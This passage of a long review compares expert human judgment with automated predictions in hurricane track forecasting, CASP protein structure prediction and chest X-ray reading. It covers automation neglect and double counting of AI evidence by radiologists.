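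HCCA, which weights models by formula, is the closest thing in the 2025 tables to an automatic version of the specialists' work. Official track forecasts in the Atlantic were slightly more accurate than HCCA up to 96 hours ahead and less accurate at 120. In the eastern Pacific they were more accurate from 48 hours onwards. The forecasters were therefore at least as good as the formula at weighting the models, though being able to see GDMI may have helped them.

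The official forecast's failure to match GDMI in 2026 is harder to excuse, because forecasters began that season knowing that GDMI had led the year before. They would probably have had smaller track errors if they had simply copied it. This may be automation neglect, but forecasters may also have reasons other than accuracy for not fully following the latest model.

### Consistency between forecasts

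The Center also tries to avoid large swings from one forecast to the next. Emergency managers find it hard to plan an evacuation if the predicted landfall moves back and forth along the coast every six hours. Lowry says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. When a model's track suddenly shifts, forecasters usually move the official track part of the way and wait to see whether the next runs show the same shift.

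How much accuracy this loses depends on how often the shifts last. Suppose a model moves its predicted landfall 60 miles east, and in past records an average of 40 miles of such a shift survives in later runs. The best estimate is then a 40-mile move. Compared with that estimate, moving the official track only 20 miles adds 20², or 400, to the expected squared error, and copying the model's full 60 miles adds the same amount. Forecasters who moved the track 40 miles would be both steadier and more accurate than the model.

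In this example, both the cautious forecasters and the model have predictable errors. An efficient forecaster's revisions should average zero, because any expected change would already be in the current forecast. If the official track always moves gradually, its next move will tend to continue in the same direction, whereas a model that often jumps and then returns will tend to move back after a jump.

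Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much the four- and five-day forecasts issued from 2023 to 2025 changed from one forecast to the next. In both oceans, the official forecasts were more consistent than HCCA and three leading physics-based models, and had smaller errors. In the Atlantic, they were also more consistent than the Center's other main consensus and about as accurate. So consistency apparently didn't make the official forecasts less accurate than most of the older guidance. They did not include GDMI in the comparison, and nobody has measured how much of the official forecast's gap with GDMI comes from deliberate caution.

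The two goals favored different forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026. The expected track shifted well to the east during the three days before the storm's closest approach. GDMI had substantially smaller track errors overall than the official forecast, but its track at first jumped around erratically, while the Center's moved east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner than GDMI and had more consistent timing.

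## Protein structures: expert groups against automatic servers

Weather forecasters mostly revise a model's output, while experts who predict protein structures usually intervene earlier, by choosing the program's inputs and how many times to run it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment is expensive. The conventional method is to grow crystals of the protein and study how they scatter X-rays, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, is far cheaper, so researchers have tried for decades to compute the shape from the sequence.

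### The contest

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested these methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they expect to solve soon, and the organizers release the proteins' sequences. Participants submit their models before the structures become public, and independent assessors compare the models with the experimental results. According to CASP (2026), assessors may not compete in the parts of the contest they judge.

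*Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) describes two kinds of entrant in the CASP contest. Server groups run fully automatic methods, while expert groups may use their own judgment and make changes by hand. A group usually submits five models of each target and marks one as its first choice. For the 2026 contest, CASP registered 195 expert groups and 74 servers.

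Expert groups and automatic servers receive the same sequence, so the experts have little private information, although they can search the literature for facts about the protein. They can also run the public servers before submitting. An expert who does this and then submits a different structure has in effect overridden the server.

### Two scores

Assessors often score a model of a single protein with GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. A model with 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score 87.5.

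Many proteins work in complexes of several chains, and a model can get each chain right but join them in the wrong place. DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well a model reproduces the place where two chains meet:

DockQ = [F + 1/(1 + (i/1.5)²) + 1/(1 + (L/8.5)²)] / 3

F is the share of the real contacts between the chains that also appear in the model. The other two terms fall as the errors i and L grow, both measured in ångströms. Here i is the typical error in the positions of the atoms near the contact, and L is the typical error in the position of one chain when the other is laid over its true position. A model with 60% of the real contacts, an i of 1.5 and an L of 8.5 scores 0.53. Assessors treat 0.23 as the minimum for an acceptable model.

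CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group is above or below the average entry. When most entries are nearly equal, a tiny difference in accuracy can move a group many places.

### Before and after AlphaFold2

Methods with human input did better than servers for much of CASP's history, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, a 2026 paper by CASP organizers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues. Early methods often built a model from the known structure of a related protein. An expert could help by finding a better relative or correcting the program's alignment of the two sequences.

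Google DeepMind won the 2018 contest with the first version of AlphaFold, a neural network. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, described a "broad sense of existential angst" among academics in the field. At the next contest, CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold2 came close to experimental accuracy on many single proteins. The best models for each target had a median GDT_TS above 90.

AlphaFold's main input besides the sequence is a multiple sequence alignment, which The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes as similar sequences from different organisms arranged next to each other. Positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein, so a better alignment gives the program more clues to the structure.

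DeepMind then released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for protein complexes. In 2022, at least one group produced a successful model for 37 of 41 complexes (90%), up from 31% in 2020. By CASP16 in 2024, most methods used some version of AlphaFold, including the new AlphaFold3. Comparing human groups with servers therefore mostly meant comparing two ways of running the same programs.

### Single proteins in CASP16

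No group of assessors found a target whose overall fold every entrant got wrong. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* calls the prediction of single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, "nearly solved". Yang-Server, an automatic server, had the highest GDT_TS score of any individual entry, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues note is unusual in the contest's history. Abriata and Dal Peraro looked at rankings by first-choice models and found that the public AlphaFold3 server came second and was essentially indistinguishable from other top groups, including human experts.

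The best groups improved on AlphaFold mainly by producing fewer poor models, since they could hardly improve the good ones. Proteins of at least 500 amino acids accounted for 18 of the 21 units for which even the best model scored below 90.

Accuracy barely rose between 2022 and 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that for most proteins the models already agree with experiment to within experimental uncertainty. If so, comparing models with experiments can no longer show whether an expert's small change is an improvement. Computed models have sometimes helped laboratories correct minor errors in their experimental structures, and in CASP16 an assessor suggested possible improvements to three of them.

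### How the best groups improved on complexes

Protein complexes left more room for improvement. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the 40 targets to high accuracy. With antibody targets excluded, the best group's first-choice models had an average DockQ score of 0.59, compared with 0.47 for ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2. Several groups also beat the AlphaFold3 server, but by a smaller margin.

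The groups that did better improved the alignment, for example by searching more databases for related sequences, and rarely moved atoms by hand. About half of all groups tried to improve the alignment in some way. The better groups also chose which part of a protein to model, called the construct. One target combined the human protein LRRK2 with a smaller protein that regulates it. The Yang lab modeled only the 154 amino acids of LRRK2 around the point of contact and reached a DockQ above 0.75. When it modeled the whole protein, it scored about 0.4, like everyone else. The trimmed models scored below average on overall shape because most of LRRK2 was missing, so trimming was useful only for modeling the contact.

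Experts also have to decide a complex's stoichiometry, the number of copies of each chain it contains. CASP16 at first withheld the stoichiometry of 28 targets, then revealed it. More than half of the 22 top groups then improved their average DockQ by over 0.05. A laboratory can often measure stoichiometry without solving the structure, so this is a rare measurement of how much a piece of private information improves a strong system's predictions.

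Without that information, a known relative could mislead groups. Two targets, each with one copy of two different chains, had a close relative with two copies of each. Many groups submitted the relative's arrangement, which was a sensible choice but wrong for these targets.

In another case, the target was a bacterial toxin made of two identical chains, and the structure of a related pair was already in the public database. AlphaFold uses known structures of single chains as templates, but not known structures of complexes. The best model reached a DockQ of 0.56, while AlphaFold's scored close to zero. Zhang and colleagues think that participants may have used the related structure when choosing their models. Anyone who knew that AlphaFold didn't use such structures had good reason to distrust its prediction for this target. The error came from not using public information, so it counts against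 even the same-information version of efficiency.

The remaining choices are how many models to generate and which to submit. AlphaFold includes random steps, so each run can give a different structure. Top groups made thousands of models per target, while the AlphaFold3 server entry used five. Zhang and colleagues worry that the contest is turning into a competition of scale. Extra models help only if the group can recognize a good one. AlphaFold3 ranked its best model first for 25% of targets, compared with the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random. Most top groups ranked their best model first for less than 40% of targets.

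How large the experts' lead appears depends on which models are ranked. Rankings based on the best of each group's five models showed some clear leaders, but rankings based on first choices showed no statistically significant differences among the top 20 groups in the main phase. A biologist who doesn't know the true structure can't use it to pick the best of five models, so the first-choice ranking better reflects the practical value of expert help.

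### An expert against his own automatic entry

*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) gives the most direct comparison. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University entered AlphaFold3 twice. His automatic entry was the five models that the public server returned. For the manual entry, he ran the same server more times and chose five models with some variety, using the server's confidence scores and his own inspection.

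The average GDT_TS for single domains was about 88, and the automatic entry's first choices were slightly better. The difference came from two domains and disappeared when Elofsson compared the best of the five predictions. For complexes, DockQ averaged 0.53 and the entries did not differ significantly. The two entries also performed equally well on RNA. The table below gives their official ranks, where lower is better, and how often they got the stoichiometry right.

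| Measure | Automatic entry | Manual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, single domains (110 entries) | 13 | 9 |
| Rank, hard single domains | 38 | 35 |
| Rank, protein complexes (81 entries) | 10 | 16 |
| Rank, hard protein complexes | 35 | 21 |
| Rank, single RNA or DNA molecules (64 entries) | 9 | 6 |
| Rank, RNA or DNA complexes (32 entries) | 8 | 12 |
| Stoichiometry right, first choice (41 targets) | 34% | 37% |
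| Stoichiometry right, any of five | 54% | 59% |

The manual entry is ahead in six of the eight rows, but the gaps are small. First-choice stoichiometry differs by one target, 15 against 14. The ranks for hard complexes might mean that expert judgment helps when the program's predictions are least certain. However, Elofsson warns that when one method appears better than another, the difference usually comes from a few targets and may be a coincidence. He concluded that he could not detect any improvement from his manual work.

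The comparison tests only two of the things experts do, making more models and choosing among them. The automatic entry also had some human help. The server couldn't take targets above 5,000 units, so Elofsson decided where to cut them and joined the pieces afterwards. He also discarded models of RNA complexes in which the chains occupied the same space, which happened in 309 of 420 cases. A person can easily see that such a model is wrong, although the problem also shows up in the server's own scores. His result is good evidence that one experienced user gained little by choosing among AlphaFold3's predictions, but it is weaker evidence about experts who change the alignment or bring in another method.

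### Antibodies

An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a target molecule, its antigen. Antibody-antigen complexes are hard to predict because the two molecules don't evolve together over long periods, as a cell's own interacting proteins do, so the alignment gives little information about where they touch. ColabFold's average DockQ on the eight antibody-antigen targets in CASP16 was 0.05.

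The human group kozakovvajda did best, with acceptable models for five of the eight targets. ClusPro, the same laboratory's automatic server, produced acceptable models for three. The human group used AlphaFold to generate varied shapes for each protein, then a docking program to try billions of ways of fitting them together. It refined the most promising fits with physical simulation and AlphaFold-Multimer, and ranked the results by AlphaFold's confidence scores. According to *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16*, the team's first choices for three of the targets had DockQ scores of 0.83, 0.93 and 0.93.

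Zhang and colleagues checked whether AlphaFold3 could have matched this with more computing. They generated 5,000 models per target and selected one for each using the program's confidence scores. The selected models averaged about 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the best group in the contest, and only two scored above 0.49. But for five of the eight targets, at least one of the 5,000 models scored 0.49 or higher. Perfect selection would therefore have produced good answers for three more targets from the same models.

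Eight targets are too few to show how large the human group's advantage is, and nobody has separated the effect of its docking program from that of its extensive sampling. The group's success does show that people could do better than AlphaFold3's default answers. The comparison with ClusPro is weaker evidence for human judgment, because the whole difference comes from two targets and the human group may simply have used more computing.

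The same group's lead did not carry over to small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to proteins. AlphaFold3, which the organizers ran as a control, beat every participating group there, including the best, kozakovvajda. Participants couldn't simply copy its answers because the public AlphaFold3 server accepted only a limited set of small molecules during the contest.

### RNA and DNA

Abriata and Dal Peraro report that predictions of RNA and DNA structures still relied heavily on known related structures and on expert intervention. For single RNA molecules, the top-ranked group, Vfold, averaged a TM-score of 0.51, and Elofsson's automatic AlphaFold3 entry averaged 0.46. TM-score measures how closely a predicted overall shape matches the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Vfold combined a traditional physics-based method with deep learning.

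Kryshtafovych and colleagues think deep learning does poorly on RNA mainly because it has too few examples to learn from, as the public database added only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. Without a related structure to work from, almost all models were poor, whether they came from old methods or new ones. The experts were therefore improving on a weak system, and their own results were weak too. Elofsson's manual selection didn't help with RNA either, so the useful expertise was probably in finding related structures and building other methods, rather than in picking out AlphaFold3's better predictions.

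### Changing the input or the output

Whether such work counts as an override depends on what one takes the system's prediction to be. If it is the structure AlphaFold produces from the standard input, then an expert overrides it by running AlphaFold with a better alignment or a shorter piece of the protein and submitting that result instead. The Yang lab's trimmed LRRK2 model improved DockQ by about 0.35.

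An expert who trims a protein before running AlphaFold again doesn't need to know how the first structure was wrong. The expert needs only to expect that the program will do better with less to model, and the second run then shows where the atoms should go. A planner who raises a sales forecast, by contrast, has to judge that it is too low. Trimming a protein is closer to the retail experiment in which people adjusted the inputs to a forecast. AlphaFold's standard run could be efficient relative to an expert who can only look at the first answer, but it is not efficient relative to one who can run the program again, because that expert will sometimes have good reason to prefer the second answer.

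For single proteins in CASP16, participants tried to identify the most accurate of about 8,040 AlphaFold models of each protein. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the best independent methods typically chose a model about 0.05 worse than the best available. Choosing by AlphaFold2's own confidence scores gave a model only about 0.02 worse. The methods were mostly programs, so this is indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that AlphaFold's confidence scores already reflect most of what an outsider can tell from its models.

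Knowing a program's general biases isn't always enough either. AlphaFold tends to predict compact structures, and it missed the large hole in the middle of one CASP16 target, a ring-like complex of six chains. Most groups' models missed the hole too. To correct the error, a group would have had to know that this complex was hollow.

### From expert work to automatic work

The CASP16 results suggest that software can capture some of the experience behind manual choices of alignments, templates and constructs, although Abriata and Dal Peraro say it cannot. Yang-Server, an automatic entry, submitted one of the two trimmed LRRK2 models that beat everyone else's. For a viral complex, only the Kihara lab's server and human entries accurately modeled the contact between the chains. The developers' expertise still mattered, but they had built it into programs that could apply it to new proteins without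 them.

Sampling was easy to automate. MassiveFold, a system that runs AlphaFold2 thousands of times with varied settings, was about as accurate on complexes as the AlphaFold3 server in Elofsson's comparison. PEZYFoldings, the group best at choosing its own models, ranked the best of its five first for 58% of targets, using a retrained version of AlphaFold2's network. Developers have also written programs, such as *StoPred*, to predict stoichiometry. In the larger collaboration that The Scientist describes, researchers added almost two million predicted complexes to a public database, far too many for experts to prepare individually.

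Experts therefore help most after a weakness is found and before a program fixes it. CASP chose its 2026 categories to focus on the remaining weaknesses, including antibodies, nucleic acids and large complexes.

On 30 November 2026, the day the CASP17 conference opened in Rome, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, stoichiometry and immune complexes (毛 and 杨, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's software, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, evaluates the candidate structures and selects one, so it automates much of what human groups did in 2024. The account comes from the winning side and doesn't compare expert groups with servers. For complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, it places the team first among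 servers only, so expert groups may have done better there.

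## Chest X-rays: how radiologists misuse accurate AI predictions

Experts in the protein contest could change a program's input and run it again. A radiologist who consults an AI system about a chest X-ray usually gets one probability for each condition and must decide how much to trust it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists did this. The study compared the AI alone, the radiologists alone and the two together, and varied whether the radiologists had information the AI lacked.

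### The experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and the rest worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. For each patient, they estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks white because something other than air fills it) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

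The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that researchers at Stanford had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image. Radiologists often also have the patient's clinical history, such as the ordering doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can settle questions the image leaves open. For example, a white patch may be fluid, pus, blood or a tumor. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

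Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, and with both. Because radiologists are expensive to hire and differ greatly in skill, every participant worked in all four conditions. The researchers used three designs, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Main weakness |
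|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, with no repeats | No patient read both with and without AI by the same person |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember earlier AI predictions |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | A second look might help by itself |

Memory doesn't seem to have distorted the results of design 2, because radiologists moved towards an AI prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

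Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, set the reference standard by reading all 324 cases with the clinical history. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

### What the AI and the clinical history added

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have matched the specialists more closely by copying the AI. But a formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own reading had an AUC of 0.88. The radiologists' readings therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

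Seeing the AI's predictions still did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The researchers measured mean absolute error, the average gap between a radiologist's estimate and the specialists' verdict, which counted as 1 or 0. With the X-ray alone, the error was 0.226. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, which could easily be chance, while the clinical history cut it by 0.009, or 4%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

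The radiologists' probability estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see those predictions. Their average error barely changed because gains on some cases cancelled losses on others. The predictions improved readings when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened both readings and follow-up decisions when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. High probabilities were too rare to show whether the predictions also help when the AI is confident that a condition is present.

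The effect also depended on the radiologist's confidence. The AI helped radiologists when they would otherwise have been unsure, but made them less accurate when they would have been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who used the predictions ideally would not get worse on average in any of these groups of cases, because they could keep their own estimate.

### The ideal way to combine two readings

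Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The model is easiest to state in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For example, a probability of 60% is the same as odds of 1.5.

Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray, puts the odds that the patient has the condition at O, and then sees the AI's prediction. Among patients who look the same to this radiologist, the likelihood ratio, L, is the frequency of that prediction in those who have the condition divided by its frequency in those who don't. If the prediction is twice as common in patients with the condition, L is 2. The ideal radiologist's new odds are O × L.

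The model lets real radiologists depart from this ideal by giving a weight to each part:

log(new odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(O)

For the ideal radiologist, b and d are both 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

In the model, radiologists can also get L itself wrong. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same image often react to the same features, so the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. Signal dependence neglect means treating the two readings as independent evidence. The radiologist then considers how common the AI's prediction is among all patients with and without the condition, instead of only among patients who look like this one.

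Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which gives odds of 0.25, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow multiplies the odds by 4 and gets odds of 1, or 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 50%. The correct answer is still 50%, because the AI's report adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplying by 4 again to reach odds of 4, or 80%.

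### Why double counting can do harm

Treating the readings as independent can even move the radiologist in the wrong direction. In the invented example below, 150 of 1,000 patients have a condition. Each cell shows how many patients have it, out of all the patients in that cell.

| | AI gives 80% | AI gives 30% | AI gives 7% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist gives 60% | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | no patients | 60 of 100 |
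| Radiologist gives 10% | no patients | 40 of 150 | 50 of 750 | 90 of 900 |
| All | 40 of 50 | 60 of 200 | 50 of 750 | 150 of 1,000 |

Both the radiologist and the AI are calibrated, as the totals show. Suppose the radiologist gives a patient a 60% probability of having the condition and the AI gives 30%. In the table, 20 of 50 such patients have the condition, so the correct probability is 40%. The AI's prediction should lower the radiologist's estimate because the AI usually gives 80% when the radiologist suspects the condition and the patient has it.

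A radiologist who ignores the overlap will raise the estimate instead. Only 15% of all patients have the condition, so a prediction of 30% seems to be evidence for it. Among all patients, that prediction is 2.43 times as common in those with the condition as in those without it. But among patients whose probability the radiologist puts at 60%, it is only 0.44 times as common in those with the condition. The next table shows what different radiologists would conclude. "Half weight" means that b is 0.5, and d is always 1.

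| How the radiologist uses the AI | New odds | Probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.5 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Combines the readings correctly | 1.5 × 0.44 = 0.67 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Automation neglect only (half weight) | 1.5 × 0.67 = 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Signal dependence neglect only | 1.5 × 2.43 = 3.6 | 78% | 0.39 |
| Both errors | 1.5 × 1.56 = 2.3 | 70% | 0.33 |

Automation neglect makes radiologists use only part of the AI's information, but they still do better than without it, because they move towards the correct probability but stop short of it. If this partial move changes a follow-up decision, the full move would have changed it too, so the new decision is the one an ideal radiologist would make. Signal dependence neglect can move radiologists past the correct probability or away from it, and so make their readings worse.

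In the last row, automation neglect limits the damage because the radiologist gives less weight to evidence they have misread. Persuading radiologists to trust an AI more could therefore make some of their readings worse, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone is harmless only when d, the weight radiologists give their own assessment, is exactly 1. If d is 0.88, a radiologist who is 90% sure of a condition would drop to about 87% after seeing an uninformative prediction, and a few decisions would change for the worse.

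### What the radiologists did

To estimate the weights, the researchers first had to know what an ideal radiologist would have concluded. They trained a program to predict the specialists' verdicts from the AI's predictions and the probabilities a radiologist gave without AI. They then compared the program's answers with what the same radiologist reported after seeing the AI's predictions. Only designs 2 and 3 could provide these pairs of readings.

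The best-fitting version of the model included both errors, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists thus gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its ideal weight and treated it as independent of their own. This version scored about 3 on the researchers' measure of misfit, while versions in which the radiologists allowed for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own scored 29 and 32.

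The strongest evidence for signal dependence neglect comes from sorting the readings by how the mistake should affect them. The researchers calculated how far the AI's prediction would move a radiologist who ignored the overlap and how far it should move one who accounted for it. The table shows how the AI changed the average error, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Change that ignores the overlap, compared with the correct change | Share of readings | Observed effect | Effect for an ideal radiologist |
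|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no larger | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Same direction, larger | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The AI helped a lot in the first group and did harm in the other two, as the model predicts. Automation neglect alone would have improved results in all three groups. The radiologists also made the same mistake as in the invented example. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the ideal response was to lower them.

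Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fear of lawsuits made them willing to raise a probability because of the AI but not to lower one.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists use an AI's predictions badly, a hospital might do better to decide in advance who reads which case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best such policy for airspace opacity. The AI reads every X-ray first, and its prediction determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides without seeing the prediction, or a radiologist decides with it. The best policy has the lowest total cost, counting the cost of wrong decisions plus $10 for each case a radiologist reads.

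The best policy depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should read up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Those are mainly cases in which the AI is uncertain and its prediction would make radiologists' readings worse. When the AI is confident that the condition is absent, its prediction improves radiologists' readings, but the AI alone is more accurate than a radiologist with its help.

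Unaided radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient, and their mistakes did as much harm as about 12 misses per 100 patients. The policy that minimized this harm did better than unaided radiologists and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. A hospital whose radiologists combined the evidence correctly would choose a different policy, giving most cases to a radiologist with the AI once the dollar cost of a miss was high. Even at $10,000 a miss, the AI would decide 21% of the cases alone, because a radiologist would never change its decision on them.

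This policy reduces the need for overrides, because radiologists never have to judge whether a confident AI prediction is wrong and usually don't see the uncertain ones. But the calculation covers one condition at a time, and an AI's predictions may be confident about a patient's heart and uncertain about the lungs. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases with uncertain predictions, which matters for breast-screening programs that divide cases this way.

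### Which radiologists benefit

The average effect is near zero, but it varies widely between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. If a hospital could identify these radiologists beforehand, it could give the AI's predictions only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for signs of which radiologists would gain from AI, using data from 140 of the same radiologists on 15 findings. On an error scale from 0 to 100, AI lowered the average error by 1.4 points for the radiologist who gained most and raised it by 1.3 points for the one who lost most. Neither years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, nor experience with AI tools reliably predicted who would gain.

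Radiologists' accuracy without AI didn't predict how much AI helped them either. Some misreadings are just bad luck, so measuring skill and improvement on the same cases makes weaker radiologists seem to gain more. Yu and colleagues measured skill on some patients and improvement on others, and the apparent link disappeared.

The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points, though this happened in only 371 readings. The radiologists apparently could not reliably tell bad predictions from good ones. This is compatible with the finding that their readings contained information the AI lacked, if radiologists form a useful opinion of the patient but don't know how to weigh it against the AI's prediction. Yu and colleagues warn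 against using the link between the AI's errors and the radiologists' errors to infer how radiologists think, because the AI's errors may be correlated with other features of a case.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data for all 227 radiologists and reached a somewhat different conclusion. He scored each reading as right or wrong on the 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate without it, and if they were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their accuracy. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain.

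These links are too small and uncertain to use in deciding who should get the AI. Neither was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists that Martin took from the earlier study's files, and the link with confidence weakened when he measured calibration differently. People who know how often they are right may be better at weighing a second opinion, but the data don't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase the gain.

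### How firm the findings are

How the AI compares with the radiologists depends heavily on the reference standard. The AI beats 78% of the radiologists, but only 61% when only cases with a clear verdict from the specialists are counted. If the standard is instead the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beats 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had the clinical history. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether the specialists or the participants were closer to the truth.

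The benefit of the clinical history is also less certain than the main result suggests. The specialists who set the standard had read the same histories, so part of the gain may just be closer agreement with them. The history brought no improvement when the standard was based on participants who saw only the X-ray. This doesn't show that the history is useless, because such a standard leaves out any information the history adds. But on the clear cases, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

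The AI's average effect was small under most standards, though it ranged from an improvement of about 3% to a deterioration of about 9%.

As in the warehouse example, the main measure of error, mean absolute error, can be lower for an answer that is too extreme. If a condition has a 30% chance of being present, a radiologist who reports 0% has a lower expected error than one who reports 30%. Uncertain AI predictions could therefore seem to reduce accuracy just by making radiologists' estimates less extreme. This can't be the whole explanation, because follow-up decisions also got worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain.

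Of the two errors in the model, signal dependence neglect has the firmer support. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's reported probabilities for over- or underconfidence, the version of the model with this error still fitted best. But the weights changed to 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, which leaves almost no automation neglect as they define it. They preregistered the experiment but not these tests of the model. They first issued the paper in 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates working papers without peer review.

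The experiment resembled ordinary work in some ways. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Before starting, they received written instructions and a video, studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to answer questions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. But the experiment did not test whether months of use, or feedback on their mistakes, would teach them when to trust this AI.

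CheXpert dates from 2019, and the participants saw only its probabilities. With a more accurate AI, radiologists would lose more accuracy by giving its predictions too little weight. They would still risk double counting evidence, because the AI's predictions would be based on the same image they were reading. A system that marked the suspicious part of the image might reduce that risk, because radiologists could check whether they had already considered that part.

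### Evidence from other scans

Other studies have also found small average gains. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement with AI help for either junior or senior radiologists. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 experiment covering several kinds of scan, radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75.4% of cases without AI and 78.3% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The least experienced radiologists gained most.

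Radiologists may respond differently to a tool after using it in daily work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The tool moves a suspicious scan to the top of the queue and highlights the area where it detects a clot. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed about level. Some radiologists still rejected half of the findings, while others accepted nearly all.

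The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how accurate the tool was, or that they had developed automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent diagnosis for each scan. Follow-up scans give only a partial check, since fewer than 4% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. The original override may have been wrong in those cases, but treatment could also have dissolved the clot.

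## Breast screening and heart scans: which reader decides which case

The clot study could check few of the radiologists' overrides because most patients had no follow-up scan. Breast screening allows a better check because programs invite the same women back every few years, so a cancer that readers overlook is usually found later.

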